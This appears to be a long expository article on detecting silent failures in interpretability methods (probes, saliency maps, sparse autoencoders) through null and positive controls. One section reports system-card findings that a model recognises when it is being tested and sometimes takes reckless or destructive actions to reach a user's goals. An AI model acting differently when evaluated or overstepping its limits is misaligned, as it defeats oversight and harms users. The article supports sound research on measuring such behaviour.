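# Detecting silent failure in interpretability methods when no ground truth exists

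## What silent failure is and why it is hard to notice

Interpretability research tries to establish what a neural network represents and how it produces its outputs. Training automatically sets the network's internal numbers, often billions of them, and nobody specifies in advance what any of them should mean. Researchers work that out afterwards with measuring methods. They usually cannot check their results against ground truth, which is independent knowledge of what the network represents or computes. A silent failure happens when a method returns a plausible result that is wrong or uninformative, with no sign of error.

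The standard example of silent failure comes from brain imaging. For *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it which emotion each person was feeling. They then ran an ordinary analysis of the time, which tests each small cube (voxel) of the scanned volume separately for a difference between the photo periods and the rest periods. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed a significance threshold of p < 0.001, and several of these formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

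The cause was the number of tests. When the data are pure noise, a threshold of 0.001 lets through about one test in a thousand, so 8,064 tests should produce about eight false positives. Signals in neighbouring voxels also tend to rise and fall together, partly because the analysis smooths the data, so false positives can cluster into something that looks like a brain region. A correction for multiple comparisons makes the threshold stricter to account for the number of tests. Bennett and colleagues applied two standard corrections, and no voxel remained significant under either one, even at a very lenient setting. Every major software package for brain imaging already offered such corrections. In the later journal version, Bennett and colleagues found that 193 of 260 relevant studies in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008 had used them, as had 9 of 42 presenters at one conference poster session.

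The fish served as a null control, a run of the same analysis on a case where the effect being looked for is known to be absent. (In a positive control, the effect is known to be present.) If the same 16 voxels had turned up in a living volunteer, they would have looked like a finding about social emotion.

### The methods and their scores

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. The vector at a given layer and token position is called an activation. Researchers generally assume that activations carry features, which are properties of the input such as "this review is positive", and that the network often stores a feature as a direction in activation space.

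A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations. To look for sentiment, they might run a thousand film reviews through the network, record one activation vector x per review, and fit weights w and an offset b so that the score w·x + b is high for positive reviews and low for negative ones. They then measure accuracy on reviews not used in the fitting.

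Accuracy depends on the score threshold that separates "positive" from "negative". AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require a threshold. It is the chance that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one. If two positive reviews score 0.9 and 0.4 and two negative ones score 0.6 and 0.1, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the detector tends to score negative examples above positive ones.

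Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labels. As Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, an SAE takes in an activation vector and rebuilds it by way of a wider hidden layer, under a constraint that keeps that layer sparse, so that only a few of its entries are active for any one input. In the basic version, for an activation x,

z = ReLU(Vx + b)

x̂ = c + Σᵢ zᵢwᵢ

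Here ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, x̂ is the reconstruction, and training sets the matrix V, the vectors b and c, and the directions wᵢ (usually held to length one). Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The first term grows with the reconstruction error and the second with the total activity in the hidden layer, and λ sets their relative weight. Some variants drop the second term and keep only the k largest entries of z. The directions wᵢ form a dictionary, and each entry in it is a latent. A researcher reads the texts on which a latent is most active and, if they are all contracts, labels it "legal language". The latent may not match any feature that the network has.

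The usual score for an SAE's reconstructions is explained variance, the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces:

1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

Both sums run over a set of activations, and x̄ is their average. The score is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for returning the average activation every time. No term in the formula measures what the latents mean.

Attribution methods score how much each part of the input or component of the model contributed to an output. When a network classifies a photograph as "dog", one common method computes how much a small change in each pixel would change the "dog" score and displays the results as a heat map over the photograph.

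Activation patching intervenes on the network. Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". A researcher runs a second prompt about the Eiffel Tower, copies one activation from that run into the Colosseum run, and looks at the output. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", the copied activation carried something that affects which city the model names.

A circuit is a set of components and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism behind one behaviour. To test it, they usually ablate the rest of the network, by setting it to zero or to an average value, and compare the outputs with those of the intact network. They treat a close match as evidence of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. Other measures of faithfulness exist, and they differ.

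The newest methods produce prose, and *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations supplied as input, so a user can give it activations from the network and ask, say, whether the text the network was processing concerns a secret. A natural-language autoencoder writes a free-form description of a given activation without needing a question.

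### How a result goes wrong

Silent failures differ in what they get wrong. In a false discovery, the method reports something that is not there, as with the fish. In a missed discovery, the method fails to find something that is there. For example, a probe may score at chance because the network stores a property in a form the probe cannot read, leading the researcher to conclude that the network lacks the property. A researcher can also draw a wrong conclusion from a correct measurement. A probe may read sentiment from a layer with 90% accuracy, and the researcher may then report that the network relies on sentiment to produce its answer, which the probe did not test.

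Most of these methods produce a result even when they fail. Fitting a probe always yields weights, a heat map has a brightest region whatever the network computes, and a describer model writes fluent sentences about any vector it is given. Researchers have even obtained presentable explanations from networks with random weights. Without ground truth, they can only judge whether a result seems sensible, and it tends to seem sensible when it matches what they expected.

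*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), by Méloux and colleagues, sorts the causes into four failure modes.

Estimation error includes noise from finite data, random seeds and analysis settings, and missing statistical corrections, as in the salmon study. A linear probe with 768 weights can fit almost any labelling of 200 sentences perfectly, so a perfect score on those same sentences is not evidence that the probe has found a real pattern.

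With misspecification, even the best explanation the method permits fits badly. For example, suppose a property holds if and only if exactly one of two features is present, and the activation stores only those two features, as separate directions. The best linear probe for that property misclassifies about a quarter of a balanced sample.

Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well. If every doctor in the training text is a man and every man a doctor, a probe that reads profession and a probe that reads gender make identical predictions. Lee and colleagues describe the same case for a single neuron in a translation model that switches on before a masculine Spanish article. The neuron is evidence of bias if it represents "doctor", but reflects ordinary grammar if it represents "male". Gender is a confounder here, meaning a property that varies with the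 one of interest, so a method may track it instead.

The last failure mode is a mismatch between the measurement and the claim. For example, someone might cite a probe's accuracy as proof that the network computes a property, when the property may already have been readable from the input words.

Ordinary statistical practice deals with estimation error, and Méloux and colleagues think that comparison with deliberately scrambled networks deals with much of the mismatch problem. They regard non-identifiability as the deeper trouble and give it a formal definition. Let q be a question about the network with a definite answer, for instance what the output would be if one activation had a certain value. Let e be a candidate explanation that also gives an answer to q. The score of e is its expected error,

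L(e) = E[ D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q) ]

where D measures the distance between two answers and the average runs over whatever questions the researcher chose to ask. When the lowest achievable L is still high, the problem is misspecification. The task is identifiable if exactly one candidate reaches the minimum, apart from differences that the researcher has agreed in advance to ignore.

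A toy network illustrates the difficulty. Its input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. One way to test a circuit is to set every node outside it to zero. Under this test, the circuit with only A reproduces the output without error, as do the circuit with only B and the circuit with both. Preferring smaller circuits eliminates the circuit with both nodes, which is the correct one, and gives no basis for choosing between the other two because A and B are interchangeable. More inputs would not help either, but forcing individual nodes to particular values does. Forcing A to 1 while X is 0 makes the network output 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0, which rules it out. Forcing B to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only A.

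Méloux and colleagues knew which intervention would separate the candidates in this network. They call finding such interventions an open problem for large networks, where a backup route may operate only in some contexts. They also hold the broader view that most common interpretability tasks are not identifiable. Their evidence is mainly the pattern of documented instabilities, and formal proofs cover only some of the methods. Another possible view is that each failure is specific to one method and that better methods will remove it. Méloux and colleagues reply that many of the fixes so far, such as limits on a probe's capacity and random baselines, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced case by case.

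### Use on questions with no known answer

Developers already rely on these methods for questions that nothing else can settle. Several recent system cards, the documents developers publish with new models to report their tests, cover evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. When a model doesn't write something like "this looks like a test", internal measurements are the only direct evidence of this awareness. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview has sections on measuring such unspoken awareness, on unspoken awareness of a grader during training, and on emotion probes. In the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic writes that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses "indicate that it is aware that these actions are transgressive".

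Karvonen and colleagues point to the system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5 as cases with no known ground truth, so it is hard to know how far to rely on the interpretability tools. They add that most examples in the cards are hedged. In their own experiment, which used questions with checkable answers, three tools that read activations did not help predict what a model would do.

By Claude Mythos 5.2, the measurements were reported as headline results. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readouts connect the model's test awareness to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the card as reporting that 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored 6 or more, against 36% for Opus 5.5, 35%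 for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema finds the card's wording too confusing to establish the true prevalence.

Several of the failures above could affect this figure. The rise from 32% to 43% could come from a change in the models or from readout tools that over-report test-related content in newer models. "Connects to a choice" is also a causal claim, but a readout shows only that two things occur together. Interventions test causation more directly, and the April card includes a section on inhibiting the internal representations of evaluation awareness. Missed discoveries could also affect the figure, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than the company believes.

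People often defend interpretability tools as a way to generate hypotheses that other methods then test. This makes a false discovery less harmful, but only if another test exists. Often there is none for what a model is aware of but does not say, and readers take a system card's statement about such awareness as a finding.

### How often researchers check

A rare survey of how researchers use interpretability methods comes from genomics, where biologists train networks to predict, for example, where proteins bind to DNA, and then use attribution methods to see which stretches of the sequence mattered to the prediction. For their position paper *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) surveyed 3,575 papers from 2010 to 2025. Of these, 86% used a single interpretability method. Nearly half relied on looking at the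 output and judging whether it fitted known biology, and only 2.81% tested an interpretation with a laboratory experiment.

Most papers presented one to three successful examples. They typically did not report whether their authors had examined other cases, or whether any interpretation had failed to match expectations. Readers cannot estimate how often a method fails without knowing how many cases were examined.

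A language model extracted these figures from the full texts. One author checked 100 papers by hand and agreed with the model 98% of the time, so extraction errors are unlikely to change the overall findings. The selection of papers is less reliable, because the search matched abstracts on phrases such as "attention mechanism" and probably included some papers where interpretation was only a minor topic.

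Zhou and colleagues also ran a test with partial ground truth, using a database of experimentally validated binding sites. One of their networks classified 87% of test sequences correctly for the protein SP1 and 85% for TBP. For both proteins, the regions that five attribution methods ranked highest rarely overlapped the true binding sites. The same methods did reasonably well on another protein, CTCF, and single examples that looked good were easy to find.

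The database records biology, but the network may work differently. If the network predicts SP1 binding from the general mix of DNA letters around a site, a heat map that misses the site could still describe the network correctly. Zhou and colleagues therefore masked the letters in order of attributed importance and tracked the network's prediction. For SP1 and TBP, the prediction stayed high under all five methods, which they take as a sign that none of the methods had reliably located what drove it.

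## Testing a method on networks and components that contain nothing to find

The dead salmon worked as a null control because a dead fish cannot react to photographs. Interpretability researchers can easily build an equivalent for a neural network. They rerun an analysis with the same inputs, settings and scoring, but replace the trained network with one that never learned the thing in question. The simplest replacement has the same architecture and random weights. If the replacement scores as well as the trained network, the score is not evidence of anything the trained network learned.

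A single random copy makes a weak comparison, since scores vary from one set of random weights to the next. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore sets the comparison up as a significance test. The researcher runs the analysis on N random networks, counts the null scores that are at least as high as the trained network's score, and computes

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high) / (N + 1)

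The added 1s count the trained network's own result. If training made no difference to the score, that result would be one more draw from the same distribution as the N null results, equally likely to take any rank among the N + 1. Its chance of ranking first would be 1/(N + 1). With 19 null networks, the lowest possible p is 1/20 = 0.05, however far ahead the trained network is.

Suppose a sentiment probe reaches 85% accuracy on a trained network. The same procedure on 19 random copies gives accuracies between 79% and 83%, with a mean of 81% and a standard deviation of one point. None of the copies reaches 85%, so p = 1/20 = 0.05. If one had, p would be 2/20 = 0.10.

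The p-value doesn't measure the size of the effect. The trained network scores 35 points above guessing, but a network with random weights scores 31 points above it, so training adds four points. Those four points are also four standard deviations of the null scores, and researchers often report that ratio, Z, as the effect size. If the standard deviation were a tenth of a point, Z would be 40 and training would still add four points, so it helps to see the difference in the score's own units as well.

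Testing many layers raises the same multiple-comparisons problem as the salmon study. For 12 layers, the simplest correction divides the 0.05 threshold by 12, and reaching a p-value that low requires at least 239 null networks. This is practical for a probe, which needs only a pass over the same inputs and a new fit for each null network, but an SAE has to be trained again each time.

### Saliency maps

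The best-known early use of randomised networks as a check was in image classification. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested attribution methods that produce heat maps called saliency maps, mainly on Inception v3, a network that sorts photographs into categories. They replaced its trained weights with random ones in 17 steps, from the output down to the input, and recomputed the map after each step. They also ran a version that randomised one layer at a time while keeping the trained weights in the others.

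"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also tests saliency methods on a network trained with shuffled labels, so that a picture of a 7 might carry the label 3. The network was trained until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. It can do this only by memorising them, and on new images it does no better than guessing. The paper then compares this network's saliency maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If the map for a CT scan stays the same after training on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map doesn't explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

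Adebayo and colleagues used four measures of similarity to compare maps. Two were Spearman rank correlations, which compare the order in which two maps rank the pixels. One kept the sign of each attribution, which separates evidence for a category from evidence against it, and the other used absolute values. The third measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares local patterns of light and dark, and the fourth, based on histograms of gradients, compares the directions of edges.

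Randomizing the network's weights changed both plain gradient maps, which score pixels by the effect of small changes to them, and GradCAM maps, which are computed from the last convolutional layer. Adebayo and colleagues count both methods as passing. Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps barely changed even when every weight in the network was random. Guided BackProp discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, and Guided GradCAM multiplies Guided BackProp's maps by GradCAM's.

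Two other methods, gradient × input and integrated gradients, gave mixed results. Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Integrated gradients averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. With either method, the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. But the correlation of absolute values stayed high, and a viewer could still make out the photographed bird in the maps. Even GradCAM's pass depends on the measure, since by SSIM its maps stayed about as similar as those of Guided BackProp. The measure also matters in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which applies the weight test to a new image classifier and reports higher similarity by Pearson correlation than by rank correlation.

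The multiplication explains much of the mixed result. A handwritten digit on a black background has pixel values of zero outside the digit, so the product traces the digit whatever the gradients are. Adebayo and colleagues compare the methods that failed outright to edge detectors, simple filters that mark sharp transitions in an image without a trained model. In a one-layer network with a single small filter, they show that the gradient at a pixel depends only on which neighbouring units are active. Edges have a different pattern of active units from uniform areas, so they stand out even if the filter is random. Someone who expects the network to use the bird's outline will therefore find that outline in the map.

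### Objections to the saliency tests

The test assumes that a correct map for a random network would differ from a correct map for a trained one. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that this assumption may fail on the usual data. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, and a random network's output also depends on it, so an accurate method could highlight the digit for both networks. Most ImageNet photographs similarly show one centred object.

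They built tasks in which the two correct maps should differ. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit image, then trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit. In another, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the right answer. On these tasks, the Guided BackProp maps highlighted the relevant object and differed visibly from the random network's maps, as the plain gradient maps did.

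Yona and Greenfeld express the correction as an average over tasks. For an image x, the effect of the model on the map is

Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · Pr(t | x)

where S is the saliency map, Mₜ a network trained on task t, M′ a random network, and Pr(t | x) the probability of the task given the image. Under this criterion, one task with clearly different maps is usually enough for a method to pass. Yona and Greenfeld accept the consequence, which is that the test may be too weak to separate the available methods.

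Their evidence consists of example images for two methods, and it does not overturn the original warning. Guided BackProp can reflect what a network has learned, but its map for an ordinary photograph would look much the same if the network had learned nothing. Someone using the method to debug an ordinary classifier has only that map to judge from.

The result of the weight test also depends on the type of data. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, ran the test on integrated gradients with and without the final multiplication. On images, the full version kept the picture's structure, while the version without the multiplier looked random from about the third randomised layer on, and its SSIM score was roughly half that of the full version. On text, they used a language model fine-tuned to classify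 film reviews, and the attributions from both versions changed as soon as the weights did. For text, the method sums the attributions over the entries of each token's vector to get one number per token, so positive and negative terms largely cancel and the input's own pattern disappears.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend computing maps both with and without the multiplier, which shows how much of a map comes from the input alone. But if the multiplier is dropped for good, the attributions no longer add up to the difference between the network's output on the real input and its output on the blank one.

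Other researchers changed the methods instead of the test. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) presents modified versions of gradient × input and a related method. The outline of a bird or a digit largely disappears from their maps once the weights are random. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticises the top-down order of randomisation. While only the top layers are random, the lower layers still respond to the object exactly as before, so a map that still shows the object may be correct. Results can also differ between networks. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), a single saliency method failed the weight test on one of several object detectors.

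### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

An SAE yields a dictionary of latents for any set of activations, including those of an untrained network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025) trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomised versions of the same models. In one version, they redrew every weight matrix as noise with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix. In another, they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each input token, and redrew the rest. They also used the models' actual weights from before the first training step.

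They added a harsher control that kept the network's trained weights but replaced a token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token appeared. The word "security", for example, then had a different vector at each occurrence, so nothing in the activations could identify it.

Heap and colleagues scored 100 latents per SAE. For each latent, they gave a language model the texts on which the latent was most active, and the model wrote a description. They then gave the model texts with certain tokens marked, and it judged from the description alone whether the marked tokens activate the latent. They reported the AUROC.

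In the largest model, the curves for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. Explained variance was also broadly similar for trained and randomised networks. The gap was wider in the smallest models, where the randomised versions scored lower. Two earlier studies found clear differences between trained and random networks, one in a one-layer language model and the other in models of chess games, so the result does not hold for every network and kind of data.

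The noise control shows that the score can fall when there is nothing to describe, but in the ordinary random networks there are still tokens to describe. Each token enters with the same vector every time, and random layers transform that vector without making it unrecognisable. Some latents from random networks had strongest examples that all involved "trainers", "papers" or "tasks". Descriptions of such latents are easy to write and apply.

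Heap and colleagues also measured the entropy of each latent's activity across tokens. Entropy is zero for a latent that responds to only one token and grows as its activity spreads over more. It rose in later layers of the trained models but not in those of the randomised ones. Only the trained model had latents that responded to many tokens and still had accurate descriptions. The average interpretability score did not reflect these differences.

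The latents of an SAE trained on a random network do match something in the activations, so the SAE is not necessarily wrong. But it would be a mistake to take a high average score as evidence of learned computation. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may well capture more from trained models than from random ones. They leave open why SAEs find so much structure in random networks. In toy experiments, random layers preserved sparse structure in the input and sometimes seemed to add to it.

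### Random parts inside a sparse autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and randomized parts of the SAE. An SAE's encoder determines when each latent is active, and its decoder is a dictionary of directions. The Frozen Decoder baseline keeps random directions fixed while the encoder trains. The Frozen Encoder baseline keeps random encoder weights fixed and trains only the activation thresholds and the decoder. The Soft-Frozen Decoder baseline starts from random directions and lets them move, but after each training step it pulls back any direction whose cosine similarity with its starting point has dropped below 0.8.

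They trained these baselines and ordinary SAEs on two layers of Google's Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Meta's Llama-3-8B, both open models, using 500 million tokens of web text. The dictionaries had 73,728 latents for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama.

The comparison used three scores besides explained variance. For interpretability, a language model again uses a written description of a latent to predict which of 100 texts activate it. Half of the texts do, so guessing gives 0.5. Sparse probing picks the single latent that best separates examples of a concept, such as positive reviews, from other texts, and measures how accurately a probe on that latent alone predicts the concept. Causal editing replaces some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still answer that people there speak French. The score averages how well the edit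 makes the intended change and how well it preserves everything else.

In the main comparison, the baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these scores are not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They direct this criticism at how researchers evaluate SAEs and support it with a separate experiment on synthetic data.

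These figures take the best baseline for each score, and no single baseline achieves all of them. The results for one common SAE design, BatchTopK, at layer 12 of Gemma are as follows:

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
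| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The two strict baselines are far behind the fully trained SAEs on explained variance and clearly behind on causal editing. Across all three layers, with three random seeds each, the fully trained SAEs did significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. It is therefore too strong to say that the baselines as a group match the trained SAEs, although the gaps are often smaller than one would expect between a learned dictionary and a random one.

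The right null also depends on which part of the SAE a score measures. Interpretability and sparse probing both depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. The Frozen Decoder has a fully trained encoder, so its 0.69 on sparse probing is not the score of a random component. The Frozen Encoder is the relevant null for both scores, and it reaches 0.64 on sparse probing. Only about 30% of its latents score above 0.7 on interpretability, while fully trained latents average 0.90. The interpretability score therefore does separate learned from random activation patterns when the null has a random encoder.

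A sparse probing score of 0.64 is still well above 0.5. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, since some of its tens of thousands of random latents will correlate with any given concept. The language model's activations also raise the score, because they already carry the concept and a random direction picks up part of that information.

Of the baselines, the Soft-Frozen Decoder has the most freedom and comes closest to the fully trained SAE. A cosine of 0.8 with the starting direction is an angle of about 37 degrees. This is very close in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any latent could reach the exact direction of a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵.

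But a latent can be useful without matching a feature's direction exactly. If a random starting direction r is at right angles to a feature direction f, the vector 0.8r + 0.6f has length one and stays within the limit. Its cosine with the feature is 0.6, nearly thirty times the typical chance value. The Soft-Frozen Decoder can therefore learn a good deal about features, so its strong scores are weak evidence that random directions are enough.

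Korznikov and colleagues also tightened the limit to a cosine of 0.95, or about 18 degrees. Causal editing fell only from 0.728 to 0.681 and sparse probing from 0.659 to 0.637, which they take as a sign that these scores hardly depend on what the directions learn. Freezing the directions completely, from the same kind of random start, lowered causal editing much further, to 0.562, and explained variance from 0.691 to 0.430. The last 18 degrees of freedom mattered more than the 19 before them. (Sparse probing did not fall, as one would expect of a score that depends on the encoder.)

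This fits a result from ordinary training. After 5% of the training steps, one SAE had reached an explained variance of 0.80, against a final 0.86, while most of its directions were still close to their random start. The paper calls this "lazy" training, in which small adjustments produce most of the improvement. Much of the disagreement is about whether a small adjustment towards a feature counts as learning it, and the scores cannot settle that.

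The causal editing results from the other two layers are weak evidence. On Llama, one Frozen Decoder SAE failed completely, with an explained variance of 0.000 and a sparse probing score of exactly 0.500. It still scored 0.485 on causal editing, against 0.527 for the fully trained SAE of the same design. This is probably because the score is an average, and an edit that changes nothing scores zero for making the intended change but nearly full marks for preserving everything else. The trained SAE scored only slightly higher, so it showed almost no editing success for a random baseline to match.

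For new SAE designs, Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines on the same data with the same settings, using several seeds where possible. They also recommend comparing the SAE with the baselines on each score separately, instead of reducing the results to a single pass or fail.

### Choosing what to randomise

Probes raise the same question of what a null removes. Méloux and colleagues ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the language model BERT with random weights. At each layer they tested many directions for a correlation with sentiment, and some passed the usual threshold of p < 0.05. A correction for multiple comparisons would screen out those correlations. They also trained a probe on the random activations, and it predicted sentiment better than guessing. As with the SAEs, the activations still depend on the tokens, so a probe can learn which random embeddings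 go with bad reviews.

A larger experiment compared trained BERT with 100 random reinitialisations on 1,000 sentences. Every trained layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random networks, although the advantage grew in the later layers. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks.

These results do not prove that BERT fails to represent sentiment. The random networks pass the words along, and the words are nearly enough for the task, so a network may gain little accuracy by computing sentiment. Méloux and colleagues make the same point about parts of speech and suggest a contrasting task that a probe could not solve from the tokens alone. Telling "good, not bad" from "bad, not good" would be closer to that, since only the word order differs.

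Their last example used a small Pythia model and a probe that predicts a place's latitude and longitude from its name. This time they randomised only the layers after the embeddings. The trained embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Random layers lowered this to about 38% by the end of the network, while the trained layers raised it slightly, finishing about 25 standard deviations above the null. The later layers add geographical information, but most of what the probe uses was already in the embeddings. The embeddings are also a product of training, however, so a null that randomised them too would probably have shown a much larger effect of training.

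A researcher therefore has to choose the null to suit the claim. Méloux and colleagues list several options, and the frozen SAE baselines extend the list:

| What the researcher randomises | What stays in place | What a clear advantage over the null supports |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | The architecture and the input | Training contributed to the result |
| All weights except the embeddings | The learned token vectors | The later layers contributed |
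| One block of layers | The rest of the trained network | That block contributed |
| The labels used to fit a probe | The trained network's activations | The activations are related to the property |
| The axes of the activation space, by a random rotation | All distances and angles between activations | The particular neurons or axes matter |
| The encoder or the decoder of an SAE | The trained network and the other half of the SAE | Learning in that half contributed |

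A partly trained copy of the network can also serve as the null, to test what later training added. Some nulls are useless for certain methods. For example, randomly rotating the activations doesn't change the accuracy of an ordinary linear probe, because a probe with its weights rotated the same way makes the same predictions. The rotation is still a sensible null for a claim that one particular neuron represents a concept.

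### Interpreting a pass or a failure

When a method fails a null control, its result does not depend on whatever the null removed and cannot support a claim about it. The method may still describe something real, such as the edges in a photograph or the tokens in a sentence. Adebayo and colleagues therefore argue that someone debugging a trained model should reject a method that ignores the weights, but that someone studying what an architecture does before training might still use it. Researchers have also obtained causal explanations from random networks, so failures are not limited to heat maps, probes and SAEs.

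A pass shows that something the network learned affected the result, but it does not show that the explanation is correct. A program that used the network's weights to seed a random picture would pass the weight test, because any change to the weights would produce a completely different picture. A probe that tracks a confounder also passes if the trained network represents the confounder and the random networks do not.

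Null controls are therefore most useful as a minimum requirement. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), which proposes a way to read concepts from a model's neurons, requires two null checks to succeed before anyone interprets a reading. Seven further checks, such as those on the number and length of the prompts, only limit how far the reading applies.

Even a strict null control can only detect false positives. A method that reports nothing on every network, trained or random, would pass it despite missing every feature in the trained ones.

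## Checking that a measurement could have found something

If a method detects nothing, the feature may be absent, or the method may be unable to detect it. A positive control, which is a test on a case where researchers know the feature is present, helps distinguish the two. If the method also finds nothing there, its other negative results are uninformative.

Researchers can test whether a measurement could detect a signal by planting one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that along every direction measured, a model's loss grows with the square of the distance and never with a higher power. An estimator of the exponent that always returned 2 would have produced the same result. The paper therefore first tested the estimator on an artificial direction along which the loss grows with the fourth power, where it returned 4.00, and on one with ordinary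 quadratic growth, where it returned 2.00.

A strong planted signal doesn't show that the method could detect a weak one. That depends on statistical power, the probability of detecting an effect of a given size when it is present. The same calculation in reverse gives the minimum detectable effect, the smallest effect that a study can reliably distinguish from noise. For the average of n measurements with standard deviation s, at the usual 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, it is about

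2.8 · s / √n

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many measurements. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a model evaluation in which sampling more answers per question lowered the minimum detectable effect from 13.2% to 7.5%. With both minimums defined at 80% power, the evaluation with fewer answers would miss a true difference of 10% more than 40% of the time, and the one with more answers would miss it about 4% of the time.

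A study can pass its positive controls and still have too little power. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026), a paper on emotion and sound, reports a physiology analysis that passed its controls and found no effect in individual participants. Only a later power calculation showed that 30 trials per person were too few to detect any plausible effect.

Positive controls also help with interpreting partial results. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested SAE latents from two small Pythia models that were unusually active before a particular token. It removed each latent's contribution and checked whether the model's predictions of that token got worse by more than its other predictions did. This happened for 45% of the latents, against 0.5% of comparison latents with similar activity. The other 55% may lack the expected role, or they may have it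 and the test failed to detect it.

To check that the test could detect a real effect, the researchers removed directions computed from the gradient of the token's score, because removing these should have a clear effect. In Pythia-160M the test detected 90% of these directions, while 40% of the latents passed. If the test were equally sensitive to latents, the share that should have passed would be 0.40/0.90, or about 44%, so missed effects would explain few of the failures. But gradient directions are probably easier to detect than latents. In the larger Pythia-410M the control failed because removing the gradient directions often had the wrong effect, so a latent's failure in that model is weak evidence against it. In a different test, which switched latents on where they are normally silent, 65% of them passed.

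### A position where known directions look random

*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) documents six measurement failures from a research programme on whether a model's refusal of harmful requests depends on the representations it uses for moral judgement. The programme studied four open models: OLMo-3-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. Its main results are in a companion paper, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026).

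A moral direction here is the average activation on morally loaded texts minus the average on neutral ones. Three datasets give three such directions, which together span a three-dimensional moral subspace. The refusal direction comes from the same subtraction, applied to requests that the model refuses and requests that it answers. To see how far a direction v lies within the moral subspace, Reblitz-Richardson computes the projection fraction

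‖Pv‖ / ‖v‖

where P projects onto the subspace. It is 1 for a direction inside the subspace and 0 for one at right angles to it.

Two reference values give this number a meaning. As a positive control, the study projects each of the three moral directions onto the span of the other two. As a null, it projects random directions with the same covariance as the activations and takes the 95th percentile as a threshold. Averaged over the words of a text in OLMo-3, the moral directions score between 0.52 and 0.64 and the threshold is 0.26, so the measurement can pick out moral directions. (It is less good at picking out only those, since a direction for the speaker's persona scores 0.51.)

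At the decision site, the formatting token just before the model's answer, directions that are moral by construction scored only 0.40 to 0.47, below the threshold of 0.557. A low score for refusal at this position therefore doesn't show that refusal is unrelated to morality.

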